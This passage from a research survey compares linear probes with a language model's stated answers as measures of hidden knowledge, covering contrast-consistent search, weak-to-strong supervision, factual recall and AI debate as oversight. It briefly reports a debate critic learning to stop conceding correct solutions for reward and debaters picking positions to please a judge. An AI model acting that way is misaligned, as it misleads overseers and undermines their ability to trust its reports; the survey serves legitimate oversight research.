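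A transferred probe can even beat one trained on the target questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes of Llama 3.1 8B trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on 70% of MMLU. If the best linear readout for MMLU is at least as good as the transferred probe, the probe trained on MMLU failed to find it. So even with true labels for the target questions, researchers should also try probes trained on other data before they use probe accuracy as a ceiling.

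### Searching for consistency without labels

Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, had earlier proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) with other colleagues as a way to find knowledge without labels. The method starts from contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After an adjustment that removes the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No", it trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise

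$$L = \sum_i \Big[p(x_i^+) - \big(1 - p(x_i^-)\big)\Big]^2 + \min\big\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\big\}^2$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the two versions of question $i$. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second term rules out the trivial solution of always answering 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01 on that pair, whereas one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. The loss does not determine which of the two ends means "true", so the experimenter needs some labels, or another clue, to decide.

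Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking knowledge. One such probe outputs 1 for the first version and 0 for the second when the question contains an even number of words, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, and the same is true for any other yes/no property of the questions. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

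In one of their experiments, a language model called Chinchilla had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, and they chose her opinion at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without this sentence, but when it was added they predicted Alice's opinion accurately and largely failed to predict the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression with true labels worked well in all their experiments, so the sentiment was still readable, but the unsupervised methods had no way to identify it as the feature to read.

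The results for CCS on the quirky models are more favourable when it is trained on Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues found that, with this training, CCS rarely matched the model's output when that output repeated Bob's mistakes, and that its score on Alice's easy questions predicted its score on Bob's hard ones. A method without labels is attractive because it can train directly on the questions nobody can answer. But when the researchers trained CCS on all examples, including Bob's, its recovery on his hard questions fell from 54% to 15%. Recovery with the method based on the top principal component, the direction of greatest variation, fell from 54% to 36%.

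### When the probe reads the supervisor's beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have a similar problem. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict the text people write. Those beliefs are mostly consistent too, so a search for consistent features may find someone else's beliefs instead of the model's knowledge. The researchers caution that their experiment does not prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs, since the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

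The risk is greater when the labels come from a supervisor. If the activations contain a feature for the supervisor's answers, a linear probe trained on such labels can become a human simulator, which answers as the supervisor would. The quirky models show that such features can exist. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts and applied them in Alice's contexts. The probes tended to keep predicting Bob's answers even though the model was now giving the correct ones.

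Testing probes on more of the supervisor's labels would make a probe that imitates the supervisor look better than one that gives true answers. If the supervisor is right on 70% of hard questions, a probe that always gives the true answer would agree with 70% of the supervisor's labels on those questions, while a perfect imitation of the supervisor would agree with all of them. True labels for easy questions can distinguish the two probes only if the supervisor also gets some easy questions wrong.

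*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's ability to represent evaluators. During training, the model receives a description of how strong the oversight is, ranging from weak to strong. In deployment, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator. The method still relies on transfer from easier cases, because no ideal evaluator labelled any of the training data.

### Distracting features, imbalanced data and impossible tasks

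Benchmarks may make these methods look better than they would be in use. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual datasets have no feature more prominent than truth, equal numbers of true and false examples, and only questions with a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested probes and prompting on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, neither of which had been trained further after pre-training.

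The prompting methods used the margin between the model's outputs for two answer words, such as "True" and "False". The simplest version asked the question directly. Bootstrapped prompting added other questions and the model's earlier answers to them to the prompt, then repeated this with the new answers. The probes included CCS, the top principal component, ensembles of many probes, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger.

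To test the effect of distractions, Canavan and colleagues asked which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was better, and added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Odd punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model's representations.

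Results on more natural data show where probes and prompting differed:

| Test | Prompting without true labels | Probes without true labels for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Is a political statement factually correct? | All methods followed its political leaning more closely than its correctness | The same, except for ensembles of principal components |
| Is a comment sexually explicit? | Only bootstrapped prompting clearly avoided following toxicity instead | All followed toxicity about as much or more |
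| Is a sequence of computer commands malicious? (99% or 100% safe training examples) | AUROC of 0.75 at most | Easy-to-hard probe on the 70B model 0.87, all others 0.75 at most |
| Mathematics mixed with political opinions | Relative confidence below 60% | Relative confidence below 60% |

In the first two tests, the prompt stated plainly which property to judge, but methods that read the output and methods that read activations both tracked the distracting feature instead. Switching from answers to probes therefore does not help when another feature is more prominent than the truth.

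The third test mimics a search for rare misbehaviour, where nearly all the available examples are harmless. The easy-to-hard probe did strikingly well even though it had trained only on comparisons of numbers. Because it had not trained on the command sequences, their imbalance could not affect it. But on the 8B model the same kind of probe reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same study, adds that unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as the length of the answer. Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On mathematics, CCS and the top principal component did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, and significantly worse when every one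 was right.

The fourth test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as that the right to bear arms deserves legal protection. A good method should score correct solutions high, wrong ones low and opinions in between. Relative confidence measures this as the share of the variance in all scores, with both sets weighted equally, that comes from variation among the mathematics scores. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 100% if the opinions cluster in the middle. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached 60% relative confidence. Bootstrapped prompting labelled all politically liberal answers as correct, and CCS learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. When interpreting a probe gap, a high-confidence probe score is therefore no evidence that the question has an answer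 the model could know.

These tests may even overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. Canavan and colleagues used true labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true", and chose the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics problems. However, they did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they acknowledge that some of the datasets are artificial. They warn that without labels for the real task, such failures can go unnoticed because the probe still returns an answer to every question.

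### A few good labels or many weak ones

In practice, true labels are usually available for some hard questions but not all. An expert may be able to answer a few after long study, while cheaper and less reliable labels are plentiful. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how best to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of label. They used Qwen-1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, which they fine-tuned first on weak labels and then on good ones. The table gives the best result for each budget when one good label costs as much as ten weak ones, averaged over three datasets.

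| Budget, in good labels | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | about 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | about 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With very small budgets, the number of labels matters more than their quality, because the model can learn what the task is even from weak labels. With large budgets, good labels alone work best. With budgets in between, a mixture works best, such as 128 good labels and 1,290 weak ones, which would cost 257 units. Adding two worked examples to every prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost. Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, 256 to 1,024 good labels elicited most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably elicit the 8B version's.

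Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned whole models, not probes, so their thresholds may not apply to a linear readout of frozen activations. A probe can adjust far less than a fine-tuned model, so it may stop improving after fewer labels. It may also be more vulnerable to the supervisor's systematic mistakes, because training doesn't change the features it reads.

Using a probe as a ceiling also requires good labels for testing, because its accuracy can't be measured without them. If an experimenter can afford 100 expert answers to hard questions and uses them all for training, the probe's accuracy remains unknown. Training on easy questions or weak labels and keeping the expert answers for testing would at least give an estimate. If the measured accuracy were 78%, the standard error would be about 4 points, so the test could detect a large probe gap but not a small one.

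## Measuring what the model says

A probe gap is the difference between probe accuracy and stated accuracy, and stated accuracy also depends on the experimenter's choices. On one logic task, an experimenter could report a gap of 40 percentage points, 9 points or none for the same model and probe, depending only on how the model gives its answer.

The table lists the main ways to read a model's judgement, ordered roughly by how much access the experimenter needs.

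| Reading | What the experimenter uses | Why it may understate the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The reply as written | The reply may contain no usable answer |
| Forced choice | The permitted answer token with the highest score | A fixed preference for one answer can outweigh the evidence |
| Output margin | The difference between two answer tokens' scores | The scores may carry less information than the activations |
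| P(True) | The probability of "True" when the model checks a proposed answer | The result depends on the wording of the second prompt |
| Linear probe | Activations and labels | The information may not be in linear form |

The first four are output-only readings. P(True) needs the same access as the output margin but uses a separate checking prompt. If the experimenter computes it from two answer tokens alone, then

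$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma(m)$$

where $m$ is the margin between those two tokens in the checking prompt. Since $\sigma$ rises with $m$, both rank a set of proposed answers in the same order.

### A model that always answered YES

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES on every trial in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. In each trial, the model was given premises and a candidate conclusion and had to answer in one word whether the conclusion followed. The trials used 30 patterns of logical proof, each written out in 20 subject areas. Half of the 1,200 candidate conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, usually one that changed a statement from positive to negative or the reverse.

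The model still answered YES every time when the researchers reversed the order of the two options. Yet a linear probe, tested only on proof patterns it had not seen in training, classified 89.8% of the candidates correctly.

The margins explain most of the difference. Their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero and none was negative, so the forced choice was always YES. But valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones. The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the proof patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. With a threshold of about 2.9 instead of 0, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, but it required knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

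| Reading of the 0.6B model | Accuracy | Probe accuracy minus reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 50.0% | 39.8 points |
| Output margin with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 8.8 points |
| Answer after four worked examples | 81.4% | 8.4 points |
| Answer after extended reasoning | 90.2% | −0.4 points |

Worked examples mainly shifted the margins here, rather than teaching the model the task. Adding four examples to the prompt lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, but hardly changed the margin's AUROC (0.880 to 0.893). Extended reasoning went further (see table).

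Larger models had a different problem:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Output margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Free-text scoring ranks the 8B model below the 4B model, but it understates what the 8B model knows, because 113 of that model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The model was right in 93.7% of the others. Forced choice raises its accuracy by 9.5 points without a probe, a new threshold or any training. The probe's AUROC exceeds the margin's by 0.076 in the smallest model, but by only 0.010 and 0.008 in the larger two. Those last two differences are barely distinguishable from zero, although the probe got some questions right that the 4B model got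 wrong.

The researchers also varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models from three families. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). In the other 30, the labels were arbitrary letters, with "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, and the larger models' margins sometimes ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. With one order of options, the 4B model's margin did this almost every time, with an AUROC of 0.03. Moving the threshold would not correct that ranking, but reversing the margin's sign would.

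The 0.6B model already had the bias towards YES before any instruction or preference training, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the 4B base model's margins were nearly centred. An experimenter who measured a probe gap only after oversight training could therefore attribute a bias from pre-training to the oversight. Measuring the margins before oversight training as well would separate the existing bias from the effect of oversight.

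### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information about the truth, the margin and the probe together suggest why. The researchers distinguish three cases.

| Case | Output margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks answers well, but nearly all margins fall on one side of the threshold | Ranks answers well | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
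| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks answers well | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None of these methods |

"Concealed" means that the information is in the activations but not in the difference between the two scores. It does not imply an intention to hide anything. "Absent" overstates the evidence, because a linear probe can miss information in another form. Extended reasoning might also help in the second and third cases by computing the answer afresh. On the logic task, the 0.6B model is mostly miscalibrated, and a small amount of concealed information accounts for the probe's remaining lead.

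In the logic task, the probe relied partly on the plausibility of the conclusion itself. When the researchers removed the premises from the input, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. They therefore designed a second task in which the statement being judged doesn't, on its own, indicate whether it is true. The model must judge a statement about where an ant on a grid ends up after a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. Every false position is the true end of some other path, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500.

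The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little information for either to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a lead of about 0.12, which is larger than any in the logic task. The researchers describe the concealed remainder as thin, at 0.008 to 0.076, but that range excludes the short paths, where the model had partly computed the answer and most of that information was missing from the margin.

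The result least favorable to probing came when the models had to write conclusions themselves. A probe on the writing model's activations seemed to predict whether a conclusion was correct, but a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness, did better. With correctness labels based on keyword matching, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new cases and the probe 0.856. Two stronger language models then graded the conclusions more carefully. With their grades as labels, the classifier's AUROC for the 4B model was 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probe's was 0.818 and 0.837.

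Most of the models' failures were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot without knowing logic. Keyword labels made the probe look better because they also depend on the surface of the text. Even before the model began its answer, four measures of problem difficulty predicted success better than any probe did. The activations may still have contained knowledge of the right conclusion, but this kind of test could not show it. A yes/no answer avoids this problem because its surface doesn't show whether it is right.

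The tasks are artificial and in English, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether directly shifting the activations would change the answers.

### Ranking answers to factual questions

A yes/no task hands the model both possible answers. When the model has to recall a name, there may be thousands of candidates, and its first answer shows little about how it would judge the others. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measure knowledge by ranking. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including different names for the same thing, and $B$ a set of plausible wrong ones. If $S$ is any method of scoring an answer, then

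$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

This is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The full measure, $K$, averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 when the correct answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

$K$ resembles AUROC, but it only compares answers to the same question. If a method gives higher scores to all answers on easy questions, where more candidates are correct, its pooled AUROC can rise but its $K$ does not.

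The scoring method can be external, using only the model's token probabilities, or internal, using its activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method achieves a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one. They tested three external methods: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). Their internal method was a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

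One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
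| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW". P(True) does better but gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and only the probe ranks both correct answers above the rest. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the probe would classify all six answers as wrong. It would be right about four of them, the same number as P(True). Comparing accuracies would therefore miss the probe's advantage on this question, which is only in how it ranks the answers.

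The main experiment used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 test questions for each. The questions asked who someone's spouse was, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which record label represented a musician. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language model graded the answers and was over 99% accurate in a human check.

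To train the probe, the researchers chose 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They wanted the probe to learn to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. If they had trained it on all questions, it might instead have learned to detect whether the model had any knowledge of the subject.

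The probe achieved a higher average $K$ than the best external method for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its lead averaged 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a $K$ of 0.70 against 0.50, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external method every time. Llama's gap is small largely because P(True) worked well on it. If Gekhman and colleagues had tested only the probability of generating each answer, Llama's gap would have looked considerably larger.

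For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no other correct answer had appeared and that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01.

Using the probe to pick the best of the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing reference answers had been among the candidates, but in practice someone would have to supply them. So a 40% lead in ranking raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, mostly because the sampled answers often didn't include the right one.

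Gekhman and colleagues claim that hidden knowledge exists, not that they have measured all of it. They point out that many internal methods are possible and that one is enough to show existence, so their probe does not set a ceiling. The external side of the comparison is also incomplete, because their definition requires the probe to beat every external method and they tested only three. The gap would widen with a better internal method and narrow with a better prompt.

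### Why the two gaps differ in size

In the logic task, the probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by at most 0.076, or about 9%. On factual questions, the relative gap was 40%. Some of the difference comes from the tasks. The logic model had everything it needed in the prompt, and the experimenter asked it for the same judgement that the probe was trained to make. The factual questions required recalling rare facts.

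The choice of answers also disadvantaged any score based on the probability of generating an answer. The wrong answers were sampled from the model, so they were mostly answers it was likely to generate, while a reference answer that had to be added was one it was unlikely to generate. P(True) is less affected by this selection, which may be one reason it performed better.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* concludes that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Its evidence supports this for its own logic task, where the main problem was the threshold. But the threshold cannot account for the 40%, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every margin leaves that order unchanged. The 40% should instead be compared with the small lead that remained after the threshold was no longer a factor.

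Two other explanations are still possible. The first is that the probe may have learned to recognise a tidy, standard form of name. The researchers note that earlier studies lacked a control for the surface form of the answer, which did well in their own test of written conclusions. In *Inside-Out*, the probe's correct training examples were the model's top choices and matched the reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling with extra randomness. The added reference answers would also have the standard form. The second explanation is the checking prompt, which asked the model to reply with A for correct or B for incorrect. Arbitrary letters caused trouble in the logic task. Nobody has run both sets of controls on the same questions, so the share of the 40% that they would remove is unknown.

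### Reasoning and context as rivals to the probe

A model that never gives an answer directly may still give it after reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, a follow-up with the same first author, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The factual questions included the same four kinds as the earlier study. The researchers measured the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Reasoning raised this share for every model and set of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

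Surprisingly, reasoning helped even though the questions need no chain of deductions. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on the four kinds of question was 55.4%, up from 45.7% without reasoning. Real reasoning helped more, apparently because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. Giving the model a short list of those facts, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the improvement.

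The follow-up shows that a model's failure to produce an answer in 1,000 direct attempts is weak evidence that only its activations can reveal that answer. It does not show that reasoning recovers the particular answers the earlier probe ranked first, because it used different models and no probe. Its standard was also generous, since one success in 100 attempts was enough.

A suitable context can help too. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without reading any activations. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the preceding text from the article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded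 95–98% of the facts but did not know 25–33% without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known without it.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. But the gap they report between encoded and known facts depends on how they defined the two terms. They counted a fact as encoded if the model succeeded at one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded four times out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even though all the tests were equally hard. Real results are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but using a lenient standard for encoding and a strict one for knowing can still create a gap.

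### When only the probe has learned the labels

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) report a much wider gap in *Structured but Silent*. They tested whether models recognise which of three things a user's request requires: outside information, some processing of that information, and a change to an outside system, such as a booking. Each requirement has a yes/no label, giving eight possible classes. Linear probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 test requests. The same models got all three right for 54.3–69.5% when asked to write the labels after seeing definitions and four examples.

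For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 94.0% and the written labels 68.0%. The probe was fully right and the written labels were not on 29.6% of requests, and the reverse was true on 3.6%. But a classifier with no access to the model, using only words and short strings of characters in the request, scored 86.0%. That covers 18 of the 26 points between the written labels and the probe.

The probe and the text classifier were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, whereas the model saw four. Some of the definitions are conventions that a model could hardly guess. For example, setting an alarm counts as changing an outside system but not as needing outside information. The prompt gave an explicit rule about verbs for deciding whether a request changes something, and on that question the written labels were almost as accurate as the probe (98.0% against 99.2%). They were much less accurate than the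 probe on whether a request needs outside information (78.8% against 97.3%). Part of the gap may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the labelling scheme more than a failure to express knowledge.

The probes did outperform the text classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording, scoring 58–62% against 36–39%. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the probe and the prompt had different access to the model and that other prompts might do better. A fairer test would train a small classifier on the model's scores for the possible labels, using the same 1,600 examples as the probe.

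The gap can also change when the prompt and the model stay the same. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. A probe read the activations at the position of the answer. When the researchers altered the first layer, the probe was right in 99.1% of trials and the model's forced choice in 89.6%, a gap of 9.5 points. With a change of the same relative size six layers later, accuracy was 83.1% for the probe and 37.7% for the model, a gap of 45.4 points. Even in the untrained network, a probe found the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.1% by chance, so what a probe reads from the activations may not be something the model has learned.

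The kind of question can matter just as much. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a probe on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.93 at finding passages with parallel rhetorical structure, while prompting the same model scored 0.18. The measure was mean average precision, which is high when the right items rank near the top. For stories with analogous plots, probing and prompting open models both scored about 0.35. A gap measured on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of the gap on another.

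### Which reading to subtract

Experimenters should report the gap between the probe and the best output-only reading:

$$\text{Gap} = A_{\text{probe}} - \max_{r} A_{r}$$

Here $r$ ranges over the readings that use only the model's output, such as forced choice, the margin with a fitted threshold, and P(True). The experimenter should choose the best reading on development questions, as with the probe's layer, because choosing it on the test questions would make the gap look too small. Any reading with adjustable parameters should be fitted on the same labels and folds as the probe. AUROC and $K$ don't depend on the threshold, but they still depend on the prompt.

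The gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's ordinary answers is also worth reporting, since users receive those answers. For the 0.6B model, this gap was 39.8 points. A single threshold removed 31.0 points, leaving 8.8 that could be attributed to the probe's access to the activations. The two parts need different remedies. If a student trained on weak labels has only learned its supervisor's tendency to say YES, knowing the true proportion of YES answers might be enough to correct it.

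Answers given after reasoning should be reported on a separate line because they use computation the model had not done when the probe was applied to the prompt. They are still an alternative to the probe for getting the truth out of a model, and they require no access to its activations.

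## Applying the comparison to debate

A weak-to-strong student answers each question itself, so its stated accuracy is easy to define. In a debate, three outputs could count as what the model says: the answer each debater argues for, the judge's verdict, and the answers of a model later trained on such verdicts.

The debaters' arguments cannot be used as the model's stated answers when measuring a probe gap. The experimenter usually assigns each debater a side, and according to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, both debaters are usually the same system prompted to argue against itself. On every question, one copy then defends the right answer and the other defends a wrong one, so their arguments are 50% accurate whatever the model knows. If a probe on this model were 90% accurate, the gap would be 40 points and would come entirely from the rules of the debate.

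Letting debaters choose their sides does not solve the problem. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and contentious opinions. They put each question to each model five times, took the most common answer as the model's prior belief, and dropped questions on which any model changed its answer after a rewording, which left 145 of 300. Each model then read a description of a judge whose character conflicted with its belief, and chose a position to defend. The models tended to pick the position that suited the judge. They were more persuasive when defending their prior beliefs, although another model rated their arguments against those beliefs as better written. Accuracy can't be calculated for these questions because they have no agreed answers, but the design shows how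 to get a usable report from a debater by asking it separately, before it has a judge to persuade.

Training can also change what a debater's voluntary statements mean. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by late in training it rarely did.

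### A chain of accuracies

Instead of a single gap, an experimenter can measure five accuracies on the same questions.

| Accuracy | Symbol | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the debater | $P$ | Train a linear probe on the debater's activations with true labels |
| Debater asked directly | $D$ | Ask the debater for the answer, with no side assigned, and use the best output-only reading |
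| Judge after debate | $J$ | Count the correct verdicts |
| Judge alone | $J_0$ | Give the same judge the questions without the debate |
| Model trained on the verdicts | $T$ | Score its own answers to new questions |

The differences between them have separate meanings:

- $P - D$ is unreported knowledge, the debater's own probe gap.
- $D - J$ is knowledge not conveyed. The debater gives the right answer when asked, but the debate leaves the judge with the wrong one.
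- $J - T$ is knowledge not learned. The verdicts were right, but the model trained on them still answers wrongly.
- $J - J_0$ is the improvement that the debate brought to the judge.

The three losses add up to the distance from the probe to the trained model:

$$P - T = (P - D) + (D - J) + (J - T)$$

Suppose that $P$ is 90%, $D$ 88%, $J$ 71%, $J_0$ 60% and $T$ 74%. The debaters report nearly everything the probe can read, so withholding accounts for little of the 19-point gap between probe and judge. The other 17 points are the difference between the debaters and the judge. If a more capable judge read the same transcripts and reached 84%, the gap between probe and judge would shrink to 6 points without any change in the debaters.

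The last loss in this example is −3 points, because the trained model is more accurate than the verdicts. This is the weak-to-strong effect, with the judge as the weak supervisor. The experimenter would have to fit another probe to the trained model to find out whether it has further answers that it does not give.

Each difference is a net figure. On 1,000 questions, the judge might be wrong on 200 that the debater answers correctly and right on 30 that the debater gets wrong, which gives the same 17-point difference. Reporting both counts shows how much knowledge the debater failed to convey and how often the judge corrected the debater.

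### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured the links around the judge. They used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Over three rounds, the debaters defended opposite answers and could quote passages, which a tool checked against the text. Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which one model defends an assigned answer unopposed.

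| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the strongest judge, so this score is a reasonable estimate of how accurately a debater would answer if asked directly. The judge alone, without the story or a debate, scored 44.5 points lower. If that estimate holds, debate conveyed about 28 of those points and lost about 17. Human judges did better, which suggests that much of this loss was due to the model judge rather than the debaters. Transcripts were limited to 900 words, so some of the evidence may also not have reached either kind of judge.

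Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated as most convincing. This raised judge accuracy, because it helped debaters with the right answer more than their opponents. The same method lowered judge accuracy when it was used with consultants.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, replaced this selection with training. They trained Llama 3 8B on existing debate transcripts, then had it debate itself about stories from the same dataset. The reward for each speech was the judge's confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human judgments. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while more skilful consultants brought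 no such improvement.

A rise in $J$ alone could mean either that the debaters became better at explaining what they already understood or that training helped an 8-billion-parameter model understand long stories. Measuring $D$ before and after training would distinguish the two. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge pairs of one-sided arguments written independently of each other. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so hearing both sides, rather than the rebuttals, accounted for much of what helped the judge.

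### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Debaters have an obvious advantage when they can read a text that the judge can't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage by using programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could read in full. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Because the critic chose its own stance and wasn't trained to win, its stance is close to a direct report of its view.

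Elasky and colleagues scored judges and critics by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no detectable difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's stance scored within 3 points of the critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In one of these pairings, the judge had done its own checking for 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for 16–31% with one.

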